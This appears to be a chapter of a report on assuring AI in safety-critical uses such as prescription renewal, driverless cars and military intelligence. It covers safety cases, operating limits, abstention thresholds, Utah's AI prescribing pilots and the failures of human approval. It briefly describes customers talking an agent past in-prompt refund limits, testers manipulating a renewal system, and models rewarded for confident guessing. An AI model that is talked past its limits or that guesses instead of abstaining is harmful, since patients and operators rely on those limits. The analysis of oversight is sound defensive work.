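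### Safety arguments and how they go wrong

Trials, design reviews and safeguards each support part of a conclusion. Engineers combine them in a safety case, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a hierarchy. A claim at the top rests on smaller claims, and each of those rests on still smaller ones or on evidence. For renewals, the top claim might be that the system wrongly renews metformin in no more than one case in 100,000. It would rest on claims about the model's failure rate, the soundness of the blocking code and the accuracy of the clinic's records. Stating these claims separately lets a critic see that the third has no evidence behind it.

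People preparing a safety case can also end up just looking for reasons to support what everyone already believes. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had missed the danger. They had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

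Even a careful argument may be wrong, which limits how low a failure rate it can support. Suppose an argument concludes that a system fails once in a billion uses, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the system fails once in 1,000. The overall chance of failure is then about one in 100,000, and almost all of it comes from the possible mistake. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that if they rewrote their paper, they would put much more emphasis on this kind of doubt. A developer who claims that an AI system fails only once in a billion uses must be almost certain that the argument for that claim contains no serious mistake.

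### Can AI meet the classical standard?

Bloomfield and Rushby think it currently can't, because classical assurance at the strictest level requires a nearly complete understanding of how a system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, written for the New Lines Institute, a think tank, argues more broadly that even the most capable models cannot be trusted to operate without supervision where their failures would hurt someone. At a minimum, he says, a model's outputs must be accurate, and the same input must produce the same output every time. He cites Cummings, who argues that generative AI meets neither condition.

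The second condition seems too strict. A model that words its refusal differently from one run to the next is no more dangerous for it, and a model that makes the same mistake every time would satisfy the condition. Patients need every run to be acceptable, which the repeated-run tests measure directly.

Carchidi's general claim is also hard to reconcile with the more than 270 million miles that cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. Those miles can't show that the cars meet aviation's standard, and they provide little evidence about freeways. But injuries are common enough to measure, and on the city streets where the cars have driven most, people have been able to check the injury rate without understanding the neural networks. His claim is more plausible for functions with no such record.

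Most functions don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini called it absurd to claim that the same limits apply to all systems, since what anyone can establish depends on the system and the evidence available. A renewal service that is allowed one failure in 1,000 can be tested directly in a few weeks. If it is allowed only one in 100,000, it needs extensive live use or a safeguard like the blocking code. The case against relying on a model alone is much stronger for the reactor valve, because operators would have only simulations as evidence.

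Bloomfield and Rushby don't rule out AI in critical systems, but they advise claiming as little as possible for it and building the assurance around it. Carchidi wants the US government to spend $1.5 billion over five years on neuro-symbolic AI, which combines learned networks with explicit rules. Such systems could be easier to verify, provided the rules govern the actions that could hurt someone. If a network still makes those decisions and the rules only tidy up its output, the testing problem will be the same.

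## Operating limits: restricting where, when and on which cases a system acts

A system that fails too often to take over a whole function may still be good enough for part of it. The renewal system described earlier fails on one in 20 patients with kidney disease and never on anyone else. It would be dangerous in a kidney clinic, but a general practice that sent every kidney patient to a doctor could use it for the rest. *Operating limits* are the conditions, cases and powers within which a system may perform a function.

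### What a limit can restrict

Limits can apply to places, types of case, sums of money, speed or powers. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent issue refunds of up to $50, at most 200 times a day, and only to the card that paid. The shop can then lose at most $10,000 a day through the agent's refunds, and it knows this without estimating the agent's failure rate.

That guarantee holds only if something other than the model enforces the limit. If the limit is a sentence in the model's instructions, the model will usually follow it, but a customer may persuade it to make an exception. Srivastava therefore asks for limits that don't depend on the model's output, such as a maximum refund enforced by the server.

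Srivastava also distinguishes limits on scale from limits that block a particular harm. Offering the renewal system to only 5% of patients reduces how many people can be hurt, but a kidney patient among that 5% is in as much danger as before. If a serious harm is still possible and nobody has shown that it won't happen, he would permit even restricted use only with a tested safeguard that stops that harm from reaching people.

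A limit on which types of case a system handles works only if there is a way to tell which cases fall inside it. For example, a rule that excludes patients diagnosed with kidney disease will miss those whose disease is undiagnosed. A rule that excludes anyone without a recent normal kidney test is safer, but it sends many healthy people to the doctor.

### The operational design domain

Automated-driving engineers call a system's operating limits its *operational design domain*. The standard definition comes from J3016, a document by the engineering society SAE International, and covers the conditions in which a driving system is designed to work, including geography, weather, time of day and the type of road and traffic. A driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city at up to 45 mph, at any hour, but not in snow.

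J3016 defines its higher levels of automation partly by domain. A Level 4 system does all the driving within its domain and needs no human to take over. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could. If a Level 4 car meets conditions outside its domain, such as sudden snow, it has to bring itself to a reasonably safe stop, which is much easier on a side street than in the middle lane of a freeway.

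Waymo began offering the public driverless freeway rides in November 2025. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Sataua reported that several had driven into a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused freeway rides in the rest of the country but continued its city service, which gives more than half a million rides a week.

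Barring the cars only from freeway construction zones would have preserved more of the service, but the cars would have had to recognise the zones, which is roughly what they had just failed to do. Barring them from all freeways is much easier to enforce because any map shows which roads are freeways.

It was reasonable to withdraw permission for freeway driving and keep it for city streets. The same weakness might be dangerous in cities, which also have cones and police cars, but cars there travel more slowly and can stop more safely. Waymo also has a long record of injury data from city streets, whereas it had much less freeway experience to weigh against the incidents.

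### Chow's rule for passing cases on

Some limits can't be set by location because the difficulty depends on the individual case. The system then needs a rule for *abstention*, declining to act on a case and passing it to a person or another process. In 1957, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones.

Let p be the chance that the system is wrong about a case, L the cost of an error and c the cost of referring the case to someone else. Acting has an expected cost of p × L, and referring costs c. Acting is cheaper when p × L < c, so the system should act only if

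**p < c/L.**

If a doctor's review costs $20 and a wrong renewal costs $10,000 on average, the system should act only when its chance of error is below 0.2%. Here is how the rule would sort 10,000 renewal requests of varying difficulty:

| Requests | Chance of error on each | Expected cost if the system acts | Cost of referring them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.05% | $45,000 | $180,000 |
| 900 | 1% | $90,000 | $18,000 |
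| 100 | 10% | $100,000 | $2,000 |

Acting on every request would cost $235,000, and referring every one would cost $200,000. Under Chow's rule, the system acts on the first group and refers the other two, which costs $65,000 in total.

Of the 1,000 requests it refers, the system would have got only about 19 wrong. The other 981 or so referrals would look unnecessary in hindsight, even though the system followed the best possible rule. When an error does far more harm than a referral, a high rate of unnecessary referrals is therefore weak evidence that a system is too cautious.

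The simple rule assumes that the doctor never errs. If the doctor is wrong about a case with probability h, the expected loss from referring it is c + h × L, and the system should act when p < c/L + h. With h at 0.1%, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. The threshold also rises when referral is slow or dangerous. A driverless car that hands over control by stopping on a freeway creates a serious danger, and a controller that waits for an operator while a reactor leaks may create a greater one.

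### Do language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

Chow's rule needs an estimate of p for each case, and a bad estimate can undo most of its benefit. If the system estimates its chance of error at a tenth of the true value, it puts the middle group at 0.1% and acts on all 900 requests. The total cost then rises from $65,000 to $137,000.

Training may be one reason why language models estimate p badly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests give zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance, so a model that always guesses does best. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t were 99.8%, one wrong answer would cancel 499 right ones. Under this scoring, answering raises a model's expected score only if its probability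 of being right is greater than t, which is Chow's rule.

In an example OpenAI published alongside that paper, its model o4-mini answered 24% of the questions on a test of short factual questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. Ranking the models by accuracy alone would put the older one first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

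Models that reason better don't reliably abstain better. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues gave 20 models questions that had no good answer, for instance because a necessary fact was missing. Models with extra training in reasoning were on average 24% worse at declining to answer than the models they were built from. Those models are now old, but the newer ones that Rabanser and colleagues tested had improved more in calibration than in discrimination, and Chow's rule depends on both.

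None of this evidence is nearly precise enough for a 0.2% threshold. A clinic shouldn't take a model's "99.8% sure" literally, but it can use the number to rank cases and then check the ranking against real outcomes. It should check the least certain cases that the system would still handle alone. By the rule of three, about 1,500 of those cases without an error would support a failure rate below 0.2%. Checking the average over all the cases the system handles isn't enough, because thousands of easy renewals could hide a group with a 5% error rate.

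### Using AI to decide how many people look

The Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, but not to make the diagnosis. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also showed radiologists the score and marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans.

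The final results, which Jessie Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, included two years of follow-up:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
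| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Cancers that appear between screenings matter most because they include those that the radiologists missed. The researchers had decided in advance that AI support would count as no worse if it raised the rate of these cancers by less than 20%. The measured rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper end of that interval narrowly meets the test, but the result doesn't establish that AI support reduces these cancers.

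Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would have done no harm for years, and 23 of them had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. The trial also can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the marks. It is still unusually good evidence for this limited function. The randomised comparison was large, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. But the trial doesn't support letting the software clear women without a radiologist reading their scans.

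### Utah's pilot in stages

Utah's prescription renewal pilot limits which cases an AI system handles and what it can do, and sets a timetable for relaxing some of those limits. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the system renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if another clinician has already prescribed the drug. The system can't start a drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The patient photographs the bottle or label, and the system checks a national prescription database for a more recent dose. If it finds one, a doctor takes over. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists, who can see that a renewal came from an AI system, can refer it to a doctor.

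The list of 192 medicines includes vitamins and drugs for asthma, depression and high blood pressure. It excludes warfarin but includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, two other blood thinners that can cause serious bleeding. It also includes flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in some patients. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the drugs low risk, which seems right. The exceptions might justify a separate timetable.

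Doctors' review becomes lighter in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Fierce Healthcare describes the second phase differently, as a check of 10% of cases. If doctors review all 1,250 patients' renewals and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.24% on the failure rate. If they check only 10% in the second phase, they would review about 350 patients' renewals in total, and the bound would be 0.86%.

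The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no level that the system must reach. Utah's later agreement with Legion, whose system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, does set required levels. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the system must reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000.

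### Results and objections

In Doctronic's first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended, a rate that would have failed Legion's test. A second doctor sided with the system in most of the disputed cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that 97% of the recommendations had approval from at least one doctor. That figure favors the system, because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, which could only raise the approval rate.

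But 98% may also be the wrong target. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with one another. If two careful doctors agree on only 91% of renewals, no system can reliably reach 98% agreement with reviewers unless they start deferring to it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the state now expects companies to publish their disagreement rate beside a measured rate of disagreement between people. They must also publish the results that led to each change of phase.

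The system referred the other 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state as calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Chow's rule supports the state's view, since errors do much more harm than referrals.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also cited Doctronic's own analysis, which rated disagreements between doctors and the system as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The state had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases.

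Doctors' organisations objected to the plan more than to the results. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. It complained that the state hadn't consulted it and that patients who keep renewing without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch. The two have since set up a joint working group.

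More importantly, the American College of Physicians argues in a letter that agreement with doctors doesn't by itself show that a system is safe to act alone. In phase one, doctors judge a renewal mainly from information the system gathered. If the system never asked about a patient's dizzy spells, the doctor may well approve its mistaken renewal. Comparing a sample of decisions with the patients' full medical records would catch some of these errors.

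Mello also warns of "scope creep", in which approval of one use quickly leads to many more. Utah has moved quickly. As of August 2026, Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one, with a doctor checking every renewal. In September, another company, Nolla, began a pilot in which AI issues initial prescriptions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients, review prescriptions for the next 500 daily after they are issued, and then check a weekly sample.

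Nolla's limits are much tighter in other ways. The system treats only adults with acne that isn't severe, offers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, and chooses from plans that people approved in advance. A bad choice will rarely do lasting harm, so a shorter first phase is defensible. The greater risk of scope creep comes from the roughly 40 further proposals that the state has asked its medical board to help evaluate.

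### Expanding the envelope

Test pilots widen limits in a similar way. In *The Right Stuff for AI*, O'Connor, a former flight test engineer, describes how a new aircraft first taxis slowly, then quickly, and then makes a short flight around the airfield. Testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", the conditions in which they most trust the design, and move towards its edges step by step. The results determine the limits for ordinary pilots. O'Connor suggests doing the same for AI.

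The comparison is most useful as advice about the order in which to loosen limits. Starting with the safest cases reduces the harm from early mistakes, and changing one limit at a time makes it easier to see what caused a new problem. Utah's phases do this by reducing the doctors' role while keeping the list of drugs much the same. Doctronic hopes to add some injectable drugs later. If it did so while doctors were also reviewing fewer cases, a rise in errors would be harder to explain and take longer to detect.

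Gradual expansion works less well as a reason for confidence in the next step. Air behaves much the same at 420 knots as at 400, so each flight helps engineers predict the next. Nobody has a comparable theory of which medical cases a language model will handle similarly. If a model renews one blood-pressure drug well a thousand times, that might be strong or weak evidence of how it will handle a similar drug. O'Connor himself points out that an AI system's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's and may keep changing as the system learns. New kinds of case should therefore start again under full review, even when they seem only slightly different from earlier ones.

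### How much can monitoring replace?

The more problems monitoring would catch after a device's release, the weaker the evidence the FDA could accept beforehand. Crowell & Moring list three forms of monitoring from the agency's discussion paper: repeating the benchmarks against thresholds set in advance, having clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for a decline in performance as patients, data or the underlying model change. Repeating the benchmarks should reveal many changes in the model but will miss changes in the patients. Clinicians' reviews can reveal both, but only after some patients have received the wrong treatment.

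If reviewers check a random share s of cases and recognise every failure they see, each failure has a chance s of being caught, so the first one they catch will be, on average, number 1/s. If they check 5% of renewals, as Utah's third phase allows, that is the 20th bad renewal. If they check 10%, it is the tenth. These averages don't depend on how common the failure is, because a rarer failure takes longer to reach its 20th case. In practice the number will be higher, because reviewers miss some failures and more patients are exposed before each monthly check.

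The FDA's exchange is therefore reasonable when a health service could tolerate about 20 failures of the worst plausible kind. Most people would accept 20 rashes from an unsuitable acne cream, but not 20 patients receiving a clot-dissolving drug by mistake, so for that function the evidence has to come first. A regulator can also require doctors to review riskier cases more often. If they reviewed every renewal of a blood thinner and 5% of other renewals, they would catch the most dangerous errors much sooner with little extra work.

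Monitoring also relies on people reporting what they notice. Another set of slides from the State of Utah lists gaps in current regulation, including the lack of a standard way to report near misses and the lack of a clear boundary between a pilot and ordinary deployment. Without that boundary, a temporary permission can become permanent even though nobody decided it should. An expiry date helps because somebody then has to argue for renewal. Utah's agreement with Doctronic runs for 12 months, and either side can end it at any time. The bill that ALEC published would similarly start every autonomous clinical system on a provisional licence with geographic limits.

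### When old evidence stops counting

Evidence about a system can go out of date while the permission that rests on it continues. Restarting every test after every change would be safe but so expensive that companies would put off useful repairs. In R-BED, Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence carry a review date and a list of the components it depends on. What happens after a change depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relies on the changed component:

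| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Somewhat | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

A permission can't last longer than the evidence it depends on. "Review" means that a person confirms the evidence still applies. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission until a deadline, but can't justify wider limits. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported counts as unproven again, and whoever granted the permission has to reconsider it.

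If Doctronic replaced the model behind its renewal system, the doctors' agreement rate would no longer count as evidence, because it depends critically on the model. Evidence that a separate piece of code blocks metformin for patients without a recent kidney test would still hold, because that code doesn't use the model. This is a further reason to enforce limits outside the model.

The scheme's main weakness is that somebody has to decide whether a change is a patch or a major one. That is hard to judge when a supplier retrains a language model, and the supplier may describe the result as a minor improvement. Srivastava acknowledges that his rules don't cover the accumulation of many small patches, and he thinks each organisation should set its own limit on them. He calls the table a set of illustrative defaults. It would be prudent to treat any retraining of a language model as major until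 tests show otherwise.

Changing the approval threshold can matter as much as changing the model. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the requests that it now refers. The 91% agreement rate was measured on requests the system approved, so it provides almost no evidence about the more doubtful ones it refers. Doctors would need to review the newly approved kinds of request before release, as they did for the first 250 patients, while the older kinds could stay in their current phase.

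## Human approval as a safeguard

In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a doctor must approve each prescription renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. This is *human approval*, a requirement that a person decide whether an AI output takes effect. It is a common response to the objection that a function is too risky to delegate. Approval is meant to make the system's failures less likely to cause harm, but it doesn't make them less frequent.

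Human approval could make harmful errors much rarer, provided that the reviewer can see an error, has the time and authority to stop it, and makes mistakes independently of the system. Under those conditions, if a system and a doctor working alone each get 1% of cases wrong, and a mistake takes effect only when both make it, that should happen about once in 10,000 cases.

Kandikatla and Radeljić call this arrangement "human in the loop", because a person takes part in each decision. For lower risks, they consider it suitable to have a person "on the loop", who watches the system run and steps in when something looks wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Part of the law's protection therefore depends on whether people can oversee these systems effectively.

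### Why two checks are rarely independent

Many of the same cases will probably be hard for both a system and a doctor, as they are for two programs. Suppose 5% of renewals are hard, and that the system and the doctor, each working alone, get 20% of the hard ones wrong and none of the others. Each is then wrong 1% of the time. Both are wrong in 5% × 20% × 20% of cases, or one in 500. This is twenty times the rate given by the simple argument, even though neither has influenced the other.

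The doctor may catch fewer of the system's errors after seeing its answer first. If seeing a wrong answer raises the doctor's error rate on hard cases from 20% to 60%, the doctor catches only 40% of the system's errors, and a mistake gets through in one case in 167.

To judge the value of approval, an assessor needs to know what share of the system's failures the reviewer misses. The reviewer's general error rate doesn't measure this. Neither does the rate at which reviewers agree with the system, because a reviewer who approved everything would always agree with it and miss every failure.

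### Nurses and misleading predictions

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. People follow its wrong suggestions even when other evidence contradicts them, and overlook problems it fails to flag. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students watched gauges in a simulated cockpit, some of them with a computer aid. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it.

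Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran a much larger experiment on medical judgement, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They asked 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses to review ten historical intensive-care cases and rate their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. There were four conditions:

- no help from AI;
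- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency attention;
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data among the patient's vital signs;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants performed well if they showed high concern for the emergency patients and low concern for the others. They did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

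The percentages are relative to how well participants told the two groups of patients apart on their own. If they gave emergency patients an average of 8 and other patients an average of 4 without AI, a fall of 100% would be about four points, enough to make an emergency look like a routine case.

The algorithm struggled with some cases that participants found easy on their own, and when it gave a misleading prediction for one of them, participants consistently misjudged the case. Human approval should work best in such cases, because people should be able to catch the algorithm's mistakes. Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, and Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) similarly reports that explanations didn't consistently offset the harm from poor AI performance. Follow-up analyses by Morey,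 Rayo and Woods suggest that participants couldn't reliably tell which predictions were wrong. The researchers don't think participants were lazy or had knowingly left the decision to the AI.

Nearly all the participants in the experiment were students, and they couldn't see the patient in person. The figures also describe the best and worst predictions, so they don't give the tool's average effect. That effect can be estimated roughly by taking the middle of each range and assuming that every prediction is either very good or very misleading. Participants would then do better on average with AI as long as fewer than about 36% of predictions were misleading. A hospital could reasonably want such a tool but still be wrong to rely on its nurses to catch the tool's mistakes.

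### Other professions

Experiments on other professionals have had mostly similar results. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only 46%. Experience clearly helped these radiologists, although Morey, Rayo and Woods say that it doesn't reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes.

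Training may not prevent automation bias either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave chatbot advice to 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The half whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. The AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness alone probably offers little protection.

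In the Swedish breast-cancer trial, by contrast, AI support improved radiologists' work on average, in real practice and on a large scale. But the published comparison combines all the scans, so it doesn't show how often radiologists overruled the software when it was wrong.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, offers a theory of why reviewers do badly. It concerns engineers who use AI to list the ways a machine could hurt someone, and it describes four effects of reading the AI's list first:

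1. The list frames the problem, so hazards of a different kind become harder to think of.
2. Engineers spend most of their effort checking what is on the list and little looking for what is missing. Siddique estimates that checking takes 60% to 70% of the effort.
3. An engineer who notices a hazard the AI left out may doubt it and drop it.
4. Managers see the AI finish in minutes and allow less time for the whole analysis.

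Siddique argues that these effects multiply. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 70% of the hazards and the AI finds 60%. If they work separately and their omissions are independent, together they find 88%. If the engineer reads the AI's list first, and each effect removes a fifth of the engineer's remaining ability, the engineer would find only 29%. The combined list would then contain about 71% of the hazards, barely more than the engineer would have found alone.

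The fifths are invented, and Siddique has not tested whether the effects really multiply. Siddique does cite a field experiment with 758 consultants that is consistent with the theory. AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. The theory is most worrying for functions where the main danger is an omission, which seems to be the case in medical advice. A reviewer can check every sentence of a recommendation without noticing that it should have included a blood test.

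### Time and authority

A doctor who reviews 200 renewals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. At that pace, a clinic network with 10,000 renewals a day would need 50 doctors. If reading a patient's record properly takes ten minutes, it would need about 208. A network that hires only 50 has largely decided in advance how careful the review will be.

Requiring human approval can do harm in an emergency. Kandikatla and Radeljić acknowledge that review delays urgent decisions. If a reactor's steam valve has to close within a minute, an operator who studies the evidence for three minutes makes the accident worse, while one who approves immediately hasn't checked the decision.

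Kandikatla and Radeljić also argue that reviewers need enough authority and independence to challenge the system. A formal power to refuse isn't enough if reviewers suffer for using it. Someone who blocks a good output causes a delay that the manager notices the same day, while someone who approves a bad one may never hear about it. If harm does follow, the reviewer is easy to blame for a failure they had little chance of preventing. Researchers call a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

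In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher on technology policy, argued that people can't do the oversight that policies require of them, so the policies make faulty government algorithms look legitimate without fixing them. He proposed that institutions decide whether an algorithm is suitable before anyone uses it. Green is right that human approval shouldn't excuse a bad system. Institutional review also depends on fallible people, but they can spend months on a decision and examine thousands of cases at once.

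### Loss of skill

A reviewer who can catch errors today may be worse at it in two years because of *loss of skill*, a decline in someone's ability to do a task they no longer practise. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to step in when things go wrong but takes away the practice that would prepare them to do so.

Some evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began using AI to help spot adenomas. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients beforehand and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If the effect is real, it appeared within months and among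 experienced doctors.

Different skills fade at different rates. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had more trouble recognising instrument failures and keeping track of the aircraft's position without the usual displays. Those mental skills are closer to what a reviewer of AI outputs needs.

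### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes how a false report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays CNN's account that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials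 examined the underlying intelligence more closely and stopped the operation.

The account rests on four anonymous sources. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that US Central Command had not immediately responded to a request for comment. In one source's judgement, the report "almost started a war". A boarding might have caused nothing worse than a diplomatic crisis, but one wrong answer could have led to an armed clash between two nuclear powers.

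The chatbot answered an analyst's question and had no power to act, so a scheme that sorted AI only by its independence would have ranked it among the least risky systems. Its failure was dangerous because other people might have acted on the answer. Anyone who assesses an advisory function should therefore consider the most serious action that people could take based on its outputs.

People missed the error at several points before anyone caught it. The analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion, and the people who began preparing the operation relied on the analyst's report. Its familiar format apparently made the claim look like conventional intelligence, and readers may have assumed that somebody had already checked it. Unlike them, the officials who caught the error went back to the evidence. According to Schuler, CNN found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies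 for verifying AI-generated information, so it is hard to know whether the next such error would be caught the same way.

An analyst could have made this mistake without AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now studies wargames at Stanford's Hoover Institution, discussed the case in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). She said there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to feel confident and much harder to see the data's source.

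### Lavender and Minab

Two other military cases often appear in arguments about human approval, and both are harder to interpret. The first is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for the targets Lavender generated, even though it was wrong about 10% of the time. The magazine's anonymous sources said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts examined each target independently. The system's role, its error rate and the quality of the review are therefore disputed. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives a higher error rate of 10% to 20%.

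The second case is the bombing of an elementary school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that outdated data was the likely cause. US forces struck 1,000 targets that day with the help of Maven, an AI command system made by Palantir. Maven's part in the choice of the school is still unclear. Palantir has since changed the system so that it rechecks the underlying intelligence before making a recommendation.

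If the data was out of date, a person who checked the target against the same data would have approved it. Mackiewicz wants militaries to require human verification of lethal actions, reports on AI performance, and independent boards to investigate failures. A verification rule alone doesn't guarantee much, because a 20-second glance would satisfy it, but the reports and boards could show whether verification works. Whether AI should have any part in choosing targets is a separate question.

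### When review works

Stanislav Petrov is many people's idea of a good reviewer. In 1983, this Soviet officer decided not to report an apparent American missile launch to his superiors because he believed, correctly, that the computerised warning was false. His reasons didn't come from the computer. He expected a real attack to involve far more than the five missiles on his screen, and ground radar showed nothing.

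Reviewers need separate information of this kind. A doctor who reviews renewals could get it by checking the patient's full record or calling the patient, instead of relying only on the answers the system collected.

It also helps if people reach their own view before they see the machine's. Siddique describes three ways of working that avoid some or all of the effects of reading the AI's answer first:

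- The person and the AI work separately, and someone then compares the results.
- The person finishes an analysis and asks the AI what is missing.
- The person does all the reasoning and leaves only supporting tasks to the AI, such as formatting and cross-referencing.

The ship case shows the risk in the last of these, formatting. It is a safe task only if a person has done the reasoning, and readers can't tell from a well-formatted document whether anyone has.

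If a doctor has to decide every prescription renewal before seeing the system's answer, the system saves the clinic almost nothing. The clinic could require this only for the riskiest drugs and a random sample of other renewals, and use ordinary approval for the rest.

Review is also much safer when the decision is slow and someone can reverse it, because there is time for a second look and a missed error needn't be final:

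| Function | Time for review | Possible separate information | If the reviewer misses an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a customer an email | Minutes or hours | The customer's account | The company can usually send a correction |
| Renew a prescription | Hours or days | The full medical record, or a call to the patient | The pharmacist or patient may still notice |
| Board a foreign ship | Perhaps hours | The original intelligence, or a second source | Nobody can undo the boarding |
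| Close a reactor's steam valve | A minute or so | Other instruments | The accident may already be worse |

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

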